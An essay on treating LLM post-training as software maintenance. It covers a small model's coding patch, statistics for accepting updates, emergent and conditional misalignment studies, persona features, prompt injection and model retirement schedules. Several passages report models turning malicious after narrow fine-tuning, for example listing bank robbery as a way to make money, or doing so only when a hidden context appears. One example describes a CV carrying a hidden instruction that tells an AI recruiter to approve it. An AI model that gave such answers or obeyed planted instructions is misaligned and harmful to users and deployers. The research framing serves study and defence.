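Further post-training looks more like a new version of a program than a patch when judged by its effect on the weights. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (Rajbahadur, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on the training data and treats post-training as ordinary maintenance. ("Brownfield" is a builders' term for a site that already has something on it.) The paper describes how a company improved a deployed model with a small batch of new examples and checked it for side effects. This is the strongest case for premise 4, that developers can respond to events with limited, checkable changes to the same model.

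### The training mixture as a program

Rajbahadur and colleagues argue that developers program a model with data. The source code is the training mixture, which is the set of examples a developer chooses to train the model on, in chosen proportions. Each example is an instruction, and the checkpoint corresponds to the compiled program, the file that a computer runs. A developer changes the mixture and trains again, just as a programmer changes the source code and compiles it again. On this view, someone has specified the model's behaviour in data after all. The poor results of weight editing are then no objection, because programmers rarely repair a program by editing the compiled file either.

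The idea is older than ChatGPT. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed it in the essay "Software 2.0", which O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) recommended. In a passage that Willison (2022) quotes, Karpathy describes the dataset and the network's architecture as the source code, which training compiles into the finished network. On this view, most software development consists of collecting and cleaning data. Rajbahadur and colleagues apply this to a model already in use and see three difficulties.

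First, a fixed budget of computing time limits the size of the training mixture, so every new example has to displace an old one. Second, usable data is hard to get. People have written few good examples for hard problems, so a team uses a stronger "teacher" model to generate solutions, and many of its attempts fail. Third, a change meant to improve programming can damage something unrelated, and because a model's answers vary, a team needs many test runs to notice. The team also can't try every combination of choices. Five choices, such as where the data comes from and how strictly to screen it, with three options each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and each combination needs its own training run.

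### How the company made its patch

The model, TuringThinker-7B, has 7 billion parameters, and the company wanted it to do better at competitive programming. Its training mixture contained about 650,000 code examples, of which a patch could displace at most 2 percent, or 13,000. The team made the new examples in four steps:

1. They looked for stable failures. The model attempted 65 tasks from the programming contest site CodeForces in three runs, with three attempts per run. A task counted as a failure only if all nine attempts failed, which left 43 tasks. A task that the model solves half of the time would end up on this list by bad luck only once in 512 cases.
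2. A language model labelled each failed task with the five concepts it considered most essential, such as dynamic programming. Another model used these concepts to write 41,280 new problems.
3. The team removed near-duplicates, which left 20,292 problems, and a third model judged 4,064 of them to be coherent and solvable.
4. The teacher model made up to four attempts at each problem. A program kept every answer that was valid Python. It did not check whether the answer solved the problem, because running all the solutions would have cost too much.

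At first this produced only 3,412 solutions, and about three quarters of the problems had none. Some problems had example test cases that contradicted the problem statement, so the team generated new ones. The teacher also spent much of its effort rechecking the constraints in a problem, so the team listed them at the start of its reasoning. With the same limit of four attempts, the yield rose to 9,697 solutions, 2.84 times as many. If the teacher used all of its attempts, the number of tokens per usable solution fell from about 98,000 to 25,000, not counting the extra work for the two fixes.

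The released model was trained on all 9,697 examples, which replaced the same number of lower-quality synthetic ones. A patch could ship only if it raised the scores on CodeForces and on LiveCodeBench, a second programming test. The scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, could fall by no more than one point.

### Results and their uncertainty

The published experiment tests a smaller patch. Both versions of the model started from the same checkpoint and received further training on about 269,000 examples, but for the patched version, the team replaced 3,412 duplicates and alternative answers with new examples. Each version attempted every programming task 16 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 95 percent confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

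| Test | Without the patch | With the patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeForces (65 tasks) | 12.60 (6.92–18.94) | 15.19 (8.75–22.40) | +2.59 |
| LiveCodeBench (175 tasks) | 42.64 (36.36–48.93) | 48.75 (42.61–54.86) | +6.11 |
| AIME | 53.33 | 57.78 | +4.45 |
| MATH | 93.33 | 93.00 | −0.33 |

The intervals overlap because they mainly reflect which tasks happen to be in each test. Both versions attempted the same tasks, and when Rajbahadur and colleagues compared the versions task by task, both programming gains were statistically significant. The team had not used LiveCodeBench to find failures, so the patch helped with more than the 43 tasks it was based on.

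The higher yield from the two fixes to the teacher's work clearly made data cheaper to produce, but it is less clear that the fixes improved the model. A patch of the same size without them scored 47.18 on LiveCodeBench, 4.54 points better than no patch. The patch with the fixes scored only 1.57 points higher than that, and Rajbahadur and colleagues do not report whether this difference is significant.

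A more serious weakness is that the team trained only one model per condition. Sixteen attempts per task show how much one model's answers vary, but not how much the result would change if the team repeated the training. With the patch but without the fixes, the model scored 47.18 when the patch replaced old examples and only 43.75 when the team kept them all. The two training mixtures differed only by duplicates and alternative answers, which made up about 1 percent of the total. Either removing these helped a surprising amount, or repeating the training can shift the score by several points.

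Retraining a model can change its scores by chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that with this much variation, reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs per version. By the same formula, TuringThinker-7B's gain on LiveCodeBench would also need about 11 runs per version, and its gain on CodeForces about 61. Its scores may well vary less, since the model, the tests and possibly the training method were different. All three models in the Greek study did reason in Greek, as intended.

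The evidence comes from one company, one small model and one skill, contest programming, which a computer can score by running hidden tests. No such test exists for whether a chatbot is too warm. Rajbahadur and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not claim that the method works for other models or subjects. Their controlled comparison also excludes the full patch that the company shipped.

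### Rules for accepting a patch

The one-point rule for mathematics compares two measured scores, so chance can decide the outcome. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year. The published scores are consistent with the company running one year's problems three times. If so, each version gave 90 answers, and the patched one got four more right. Each answer would be worth 1.1 points, so one extra mistake would block a patch.

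Statisticians distinguish between finding no sign of harm and showing that an update is safe. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compare three kinds of rule in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. In the simplified rules, *D* is the measured change in a score, ε is the largest fall the developer will tolerate, σ is the standard error of *D*, and *z* is the multiplier that sets the confidence level. They simulated an update that improved 31 abilities but lowered one by 2.2 points, above the limit of 2.

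| Rule | Accept the update if | Harmful update accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The measured score is within the limit | *D* ≥ −ε | 41% |
| The tests do not clearly show harm | *D* + *z*σ ≥ −ε | 99.7% |
| The tests clearly show safety | *D* − *z*σ ≥ −ε | 2.6% |

The company's rule for mathematics is the first kind. The 41 percent is so high partly because the simulated harm was barely over the limit, and the rule would catch a large fall more often. The second rule becomes easier to pass as the tests get noisier, so a developer who tests less will approve more updates. The third is much safer but needs a lot of test data. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tried strict rules on real models that recognise handwritten digits, they had too little data to approve any update, even one that improved average accuracy.

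Small gains are also unreliable when a developer uses the same data to pick the best of many candidates and to measure its improvement. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examined updates to simpler machine-learning models, such as decision trees. Of the updates that seemed to gain half a point or less, 38 to 64 percent were no better on new data. Of those that seemed to gain more than two points, at most 4 percent were no better. The programming gains for TuringThinker-7B are above two points, although that threshold may not apply to language models.

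A rule can also miss damage because it tests the wrong things. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its scores for general knowledge and for following instructions rose by less than 1 percent, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4 percent. Such an update could easily pass a rule that covers only mathematics. Averages can hide losses too, since a model that forgets ten facts and learns ten others keeps the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted these losses question by question. They usually found low to moderate forgetting in widely used models, less than earlier research had suggested.

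Rajbahadur and colleagues propose five "contracts", or requirements that a team could review before it accepts a patch:

- an estimate of how much the new examples are worth, to justify their place in the mixture
- regression tests with pass marks that allow for chance
- experiments designed to learn as much as possible from a few training runs
- a record of what each part of the mixture should improve, what it displaces and what it might damage
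- a report of what the data cost and how much of it was usable, alongside the test scores

Software teams already have counterparts to most of these requirements, such as code review and release criteria. The requirement for tests that account for random variation is the hardest to meet, because it can multiply the number of training and test runs.

### The comparison item by item

| Software | Counterpart in training | How well it fits |
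|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training mixture | Partly, because the starting checkpoint also matters |
| One instruction | One example | Poorly |
| Compiler | Training run | Partly, because repeated runs give different models |
| Compiled program | Checkpoint | Well |
| Patch | Small change to the mixture | Partly, because old training leaves traces |
| Test | Benchmark | Partly, because the results vary by chance |

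A team can read a training mixture, edit it and keep old versions, as it can with source code. But the mixture alone does not determine the result, since the same examples can affect two checkpoints differently. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues had an owl-preferring model write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but only if both models came from the same base model. Nobody could have predicted this by reading the numbers.

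However, the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA's small added matrices. In one test with LoRA, a preference for wolves rose from 9 to 50 percent, but only to 13 percent when they left out the system prompt used in training. Such hidden effects are therefore probably not a problem for most patches.

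A single training example rarely corresponds to a single behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained on insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Models trained on insecure code framed as educational did not. In ordinary software, a comment calling a line of code educational doesn't change what the line does. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

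Some model behaviours depend on the mix of training examples rather than on any one example. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), 45 percent of the 17,454 training examples show code that needs no edit. The developers compared this with shares of 50 and 35 percent, presumably because the share affects how often the model leaves code alone. This supports the view that developers specify behaviour through data, though in this case they do so through the whole dataset.

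It is also hard to trace a fault to particular training examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a tracing method whose results agree well with those of retraining a model from scratch. But *Under the Influence* (2026) tests a more common method and finds that the examples it picks out, though relevant on average, do not always have the property in question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which such estimates only weakly matched the effect of removing examples or changing their weight. Tracing a fault to a larger part of the training is more realistic. OpenAI, for instance, traced the goblins to the reward for one personality.

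Compiling the same code twice normally gives programs that behave the same, but repeating a training run with a new seed does not. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82 for the same model and data, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so the direction of the change was more predictable than its size. Compiling also takes less computation. A compiler can often process just the files that changed, whereas the TuringThinker team trained on the whole mixture of about 269,000 examples, six times over, to add 3,412 new ones.

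A programmer can remove a faulty line from the next version of a program by deleting it, but deleting a training example doesn't remove its effect from a checkpoint that has already learned from it. Developers can add corrective examples, but these may only hide the fault. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no bad answers on the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when the system prompt was about coding. Going back to a checkpoint from before the faulty examples would be closer to deleting a line, but the developer would have to repeat all the later training.

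Software maintenance is therefore a better comparison for how a team organises further training than for what a single change does. A developer can give a training patch a budget, a purpose and a release test, and the model stays in use under the same name, so the work counts as maintenance. But the tests show a patch's effects only on the abilities they cover, and every patch needs at least one training run, however few examples it adds. This gives developers a reason to combine many changes in one update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but combining them makes it harder to find the cause when something goes wrong.

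## What follows when behaviour is not written in code

A model's behaviour is not written in code, so a developer who receives a complaint has no faulty line to correct. This is the main objection to premise 4, that developers can respond to events with limited, checkable changes to the same model. Developers can treat the training mixture as the program, but this only partly answers the objection. The easiest way to judge the objection is to follow one fault through its repair.

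The fault comes from an experiment at OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked the model for ten quick ways to get money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The calendar app that shows meetings an hour late makes a good comparison, because both products need the same four kinds of work:

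| Task | Calendar app | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the fault | Find the lines that calculate the time zone | Find what the training changed inside the model |
| Repairing it | Correct those lines | Train the model further, or suppress part of its processing |
| Checking the repair | Run tests with known right answers | Collect answers and have a grader judge them |
| Closing off similar cases | Correct the calculation for every meeting | Find out whether the repair carries over to similar questions |

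The model is harder to maintain in all four respects, but the gap is widest in the last two.

### Locating the fault

When a program gives the wrong meeting time, a programmer can trace the error through the code to the calculation that produced it and see from that line what went wrong. But an AI model's tendency to suggest crimes depends on a vast number of weights, which the model also uses to answer questions about recipes and taxes.

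Researchers can nevertheless find traces of such a tendency. Wang and colleagues studied the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few "features" out of a very large set. Many features correspond to a recognisable theme. The search had four steps:

1. They gave the model 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and measured how active each of 2.1 million features was.
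2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They amplified each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether it began to give malicious answers. This left ten features with a strong effect.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most influential feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model malicious, and suppressing it made the models trained on bad examples behave better. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model examined than in any aligned one. It also rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, even though the usual test found no malicious answers at that level.

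Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Amplifying one of them in Gemma 3 27B produced malicious answers up to 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful training. However, only a fifth of the roughly 30 promising features they picked per model had such an effect. Some of the features that were best at causing the fault were poor at removing it.

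Finding a feature is closer to learning which part of a program contains a bug than to learning which line, but that is still much more than the objection implies is possible. Software faults can be hard to find too. At Anthropic, a workaround hid a compiler bug from engineers for months.

A stronger doubt is whether the method would work on an ordinary complaint. Wang and colleagues point out that their case was relatively simple, because they already knew what the fault was, could trigger it easily, and compared two versions of a model separated by one short round of training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) used seven training methods to plant behaviours in 61 small models. The more realistic methods often made the planted behaviour harder to find, so successes on artificial test models may give too favourable an impression.

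### Repairing without side effects

Even when researchers can read the right answer from a model's activations, they may be unable to make the model give it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* with 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. The model Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of the hazards. But when a simple classifier used the model's activations to compare a hazardous case with a harmless one, it ranked the hazardous case higher 98 percent of the time.

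That score may be somewhat inflated. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real messages would score about 83 percent.

Basu and colleagues then pushed the model's activations towards the average pattern for hazards it had recognised. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of the 65 correct answers. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model with built-in concepts that users can turn up or down. The best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards and spoiled 25 of 47 correct answers, which was no better than adjusting concepts at random. The developer's paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026), presents adjusting concepts as a way to correct Steerling-8B without retraining it. That may work for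 other faults, but in this test it spoiled more answers than it corrected.

Further training worked much better on the malicious answers. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had started giving malicious answers after training on insecure code, and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. The share of malicious answers fell to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous case. Training on the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent, although health is unrelated to code.

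The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour stayed slightly above their original level. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice had mainly suppressed the wider effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a school of thought that criticises post-training because it can patch a behaviour without anyone understanding how it developed.

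The harder problem is that a change meant for one subject can affect others. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in 2015 that a learned system mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how the system uses all the rest. They counted this entanglement as a form of technical debt, meaning future work that a developer takes on by choosing a quick solution now. Rajbahadur and colleagues argue that post-training has the same problem.

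One example is the insecure-code experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. Afterwards the models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect in their experiments was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen model, and did not appear after training on secure code.

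Later studies measured how often this happens with other training data. Vetter and colleagues trained four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked them eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers were malicious, compared with less than half a percent after training on good advice in the same subjects. Eight questions are very few, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27 to 35 percent on 168 prompts, after training on medical, financial or sports advice.

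Not every model reacts this way. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently. Stopping the training early usually prevented the effect, and the models kept more than 90 percent of what they had learned about the intended task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares eight open models, each trained on 13 harmful datasets, and measures the change in each of eight bad behaviours as

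Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

where *r* is how often the model showed the behaviour before training and *r*′ how often it did so afterwards. A rise from 10 to 55 percent, for example, gives 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the results ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The two newest models had the lowest averages, which might mean that the problem is fading. But the Qwen model's near-zero result may be due to the training method, which left much of the model's unusual architecture unchanged, and the other model, Gemma-4-31B, still scored 0.425 for deception. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found a stronger effect in larger models, while the eight-model comparison found no clear relationship between size and the effect.

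All of these experiments deliberately used bad data, whereas a developer who patches a product tries to use good data. The experiments therefore show that a narrow change can have distant effects, but not that a typical patch does. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes a milder case from a real product. In June 2025, OpenAI updated its o4-mini model to improve the length of its answers. The company withdrew the update within a week because its monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

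Defenders of the comparison can reply that software changes cause ripple effects too. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI changed a setting to reduce GPT-5.2's thinking time at the Standard and Light levels, and accidentally reduced it at the Extended level as well. It restored the old value on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

This reply is right about the effects, but a programmer has a better idea than a model developer of where to look for them. Tools can list every part of a program that uses a changed function, and the rest usually needs less attention. There is no such list for a model's weights, so a developer who has trained a model on car maintenance has no good reason to skip the tests on financial advice.

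### Checking the repair

Time-zone conversion in a calendar app is easy to test, because a meeting at a given time in London has one correct time in New York. Testing a model's advice requires a standard for good advice. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such standards, but neither company's is a complete specification.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's standard, which has a small number of hard rules and a larger number of defaults. The hard rules, mostly prohibitions, apply whatever the user or deployer wants. The defaults cover matters such as tone and objectivity, and users or deployers can override them. For difficult cases, the Model Spec lists considerations to balance and gives short examples of good and bad answers.

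OpenAI calls the document "an interface, not an implementation". It describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, but not how to train a model to produce it. It covers the model and leaves out the rest of the product, such as memory and monitoring. It usually describes behaviour OpenAI hopes to reach within three months, so a current model may fall short.

This helps maintainers tell a fault from an intended behaviour. The bank robbery is clearly a fault. An answer that is kind but slightly evasive is harder to classify, since OpenAI wants its models to be both warm and honest. The Model Spec addresses this conflict by ruling out white lies that amount to flattery, but OpenAI acknowledges that no training process can cover every situation.

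Anthropic relies more on judgement. Most of the January 2026 text of *Claude's constitution* sets out factors for the model to weigh, while a few "hard constraints" cover things Claude should never do. In *Claude's new constitution*, the post that introduced the document, Anthropic accepts that firm rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, but argues that they can work badly in unforeseen cases. Shany notes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the rest of the document still defines terms, ranks priorities and gives many examples. A tester can check a hard constraint fairly directly, but two careful testers could disagree about the right answer to most other questions.

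OpenAI tests whether its models follow its standard, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. Another model, given the Model Spec and a short note on what to look for, rates each answer five times from 1 to 7. An answer passes if the middle rating is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed on 72 percent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. The test has fewer than three prompts per clause, and Guo and Wolfe call it a "low-resolution view". OpenAI has more detailed tests for particular subjects.

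The number of tests matters because some faults are rare. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of all requests. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 percent, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
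| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 in total. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that answers 100 million messages a day would produce 10,000 bad answers daily. Three answers without a failure on one clause of the Model Spec rule out only failure rates above 63 percent.

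Generating answers for thirty thousand trials would cost $150, at 500 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens. Judging the answers is harder, because if an automated grader wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 answers, it will raise about 30 false alarms that someone has to read.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem, because the calculation applies only to the kind of input that the developer tested. For one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20 percent that were for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no malicious answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 percent of its answers were malicious when the question specified the maritime industry.

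Suppose one message in 10,000 is about the sea and the model answers 5 percent of those maliciously. A test of 30,000 random messages would include about three about the sea and would have only a 14 percent chance of revealing the fault. A test of 59 questions about the sea would have a 95 percent chance, but a developer responding to a complaint about bank robbery would have no obvious reason to run it.

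A single score can also hide a change. In the eight-model comparison, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the eight questions that most studies use, even though discrimination rose by 0.18 on the scale above.

Much ordinary software also lacks a full specification. Maintainers often treat the old version's behaviour as the standard and check that nothing has changed except what they meant to change. They can't test every input, but they can see from the code which cases belong together. If a calendar program handles all winter dates in the same way, one winter date can stand for the rest, and repeating the test normally gives the same result. With a model, a tester can't safely assume that two similar questions will get similar answers, so a developer can infer little from a passed test about questions outside it. This is a larger difference from ordinary software than the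 lack of a full specification.

### Closing off similar cases

Once a programmer corrects a time-zone calculation, every meeting that depends on it is right, including those nobody complained about. A repaired model may still show the fault when a question resembles the bad training data. Even after 10,000 corrective examples, GPT-4o models trained on insecure code were about ten times as likely to give malicious answers when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of code, though the rate was only 0.41 percent.

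An apparently harmless dataset can leave the same kind of gap. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. But *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave malicious answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

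The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published a more general version of the argument in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research, compares two attacks that look alike. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into something like a web form, and the database carries out part of it as a command. In prompt injection, for example, a job applicant could hide a sentence in a CV that tells a recruiter's AI system to approve the CV.

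SQL injection has a complete fix. With a "parameterised query", the programmer sends the command separately from the user's text, so the database never treats that text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one series of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but both methods only make an attack less likely to succeed. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can always reword them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and advises organisations to limit how likely and how harmful an attack can be. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

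The history of SQL injection gives some reason for optimism. The attack became known in the late 1990s and peaked around 2010, and better defaults made it rare only after many break-ins. Researchers could still find a comparable solution for language models. However, the database solution relied on a distinction between commands and data that databases already made, and researchers would have to create such a distinction for today's language models.

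In the meantime, developers can prevent some of the harm in the code around the model. David C relays a rule from Simon Willison and another commenter: when a model processes text from someone, it should have no more power than that person has. A model that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to tools that strangers may not use. This protects against every wording of an attack, including those nobody has thought of, and programmers can check it like any other code. The rule works because ordinary software can block the harmful action, so it would not help with the bank robbery, where the answer itself is harmful.

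Premise 4 therefore holds for faults that cause harm through ordinary software. When the fault is in what a model tells its users, developers can make limited changes, often cheaply, but can only partly check those changes.

### Retesting and bundled releases

If a small change to the weights can affect any subject, the developer has to retest much more than the change itself. Besides the cost of a training run, this is another reason to combine many changes in one update. A simple model shows how strong the reason is. Let a full round of tests cost *F*, let λ changes become ready each month, and let each one cost the developer *h* per month while it waits. If the developer releases an update every *T* months, each change waits *T*/2 months on average, so the monthly cost is

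*F* / *T* + λ*hT* / 2.

The cheapest interval is

*T* = √(2*F* / λ*h*).

In an invented example, a round of tests costs $200,000, ten changes arise each month, and each change costs $10,000 for every month it waits. The developer should then release an update every two months, or every month if the tests cost only $50,000. It should repair an urgent fault that costs $500,000 a month at once, because waiting even one month would cost more than a separate round of tests.

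An update that bundles ten changes to a model under the same name is still maintenance, as OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o were. Expensive testing raises the maintenance bill in this cost model. At the cheapest interval, the developer spends *F*/*T* = √(λ*hF*/2) a month on testing, which is $100,000 in the first example and $50,000 in the second.

The cost of fixes moves to development only when they wait for a successor model. The successor needs a full round of tests anyway, so including a fix adds little to the cost of testing. If a new model is due in a few weeks, a separate update to the old one is worthwhile only for an urgent fault or a change that is cheap to test.

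Published records only partly support the claim that every change needs months of testing. TuringThinker-7B fits it fairly well, since the company releases tested patches to that model on a schedule. But OpenAI often makes small changes between new models. From October 2025 to May 2026, it lists five updates to the behaviour of models already in use. One, on 16 March 2026, reduced teaser-like phrases such as "You'll never believe…" only 13 days after the release of GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI could not have worked this way if the claim were true.

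The content of the five updates fits the argument better. All five concerned the Instant models, which answer without long reasoning. Four dealt mainly with tone and style, and the other with users in distress. The larger gains in ability that OpenAI announced over the same months came with new version numbers. This is what one would expect if developers make small or urgent changes straight away and save the rest for the next model.

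Competition could also explain this pattern. It already pushes OpenAI to release new versions often, so a fix that isn't urgent can wait for the next one even if testing is cheap. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what a round of tests costs and how many finished fixes were waiting for a new model, and OpenAI publishes neither figure. Broad retesting probably moves some spending from maintenance to development, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

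## Versions, support periods and the work left to others

Companies that build products on a model also have to retest when the model changes. A company that runs a customer-service bot on GPT-4.1 has written prompts that suit that model and code that reads its answers. When OpenAI withdraws GPT-4.1, the company has to test both with another model and rewrite what no longer works. This is adaptive maintenance in the ordinary software sense, but the company pays for it, so it does not appear in OpenAI's accounts. A developer's own spending therefore understates the cost of keeping products built on its models working.

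### Dated versions and moving names

A deployer's program usually reaches a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request names a model. A dated name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, refers to one saved version, while a moving name refers to the newest version the developer currently offers. OpenAI's chat-latest points to the newest Instant model in ChatGPT, and the company's *Changelog* lists an update to it on 24 June 2026. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

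A deployer who uses a moving name automatically gets every improvement and every regression. A dated name gives more control, but it fixes only the weights. The bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August 2025 were in the serving machinery, so a dated name did not protect against them. The rules for sending requests can also change. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its API from 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, a number that controls how random the answers are. A deployer whose program sets it has to remove the setting before moving to that version.

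Even a precise version number can come to refer to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, at an introductory price due to last until the end of the year. By 8 October, Google had replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash and was sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to the new model. At OpenAI and Anthropic, requests to a retired model normally fail. Rerouting keeps the deployer's product running, but it can hide the change, which a failed request would reveal.

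Whether a model with the same name is still the same product depends on what someone uses it for. A person who asks for recipes may not notice a change of version. In a forum post, *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a deployer says that its system bases decisions on the model's output, so even minor changes are a serious risk. However, that deployer had built on a preview, and OpenAI, for one, advises against using previews for critical work.

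### How much notice deployers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, but notice for previews can be as short as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, which usually seems to be a year after launch.

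Google's notice varies more. On its cloud platform, Google sets a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out and blocks new users a month before that date, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*. On 18 September 2026, Google said that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. On 2 November, it gave deployers 29 days' notice that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

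| Model | Available from | Withdrawn or rerouted | Time in service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | December 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
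| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 2026 | 8 weeks | Announced the same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | December 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days |

OpenAI announced the retirements of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with half the notice its policy calls for. Its list of retirements doesn't include a reason, and the short notice drew complaints in a thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum. Anthropic's notice periods have shortened from about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025 to between 60 and 62 days for every retirement announced in 2026.

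Retirement dates can also depend on who sells the model. Microsoft's *Model retirements* sets a minimum of 12 months of availability for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service, plus six more for existing customers. One deployer found that Google listed a retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on one of its platforms but not on the other (*Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*).

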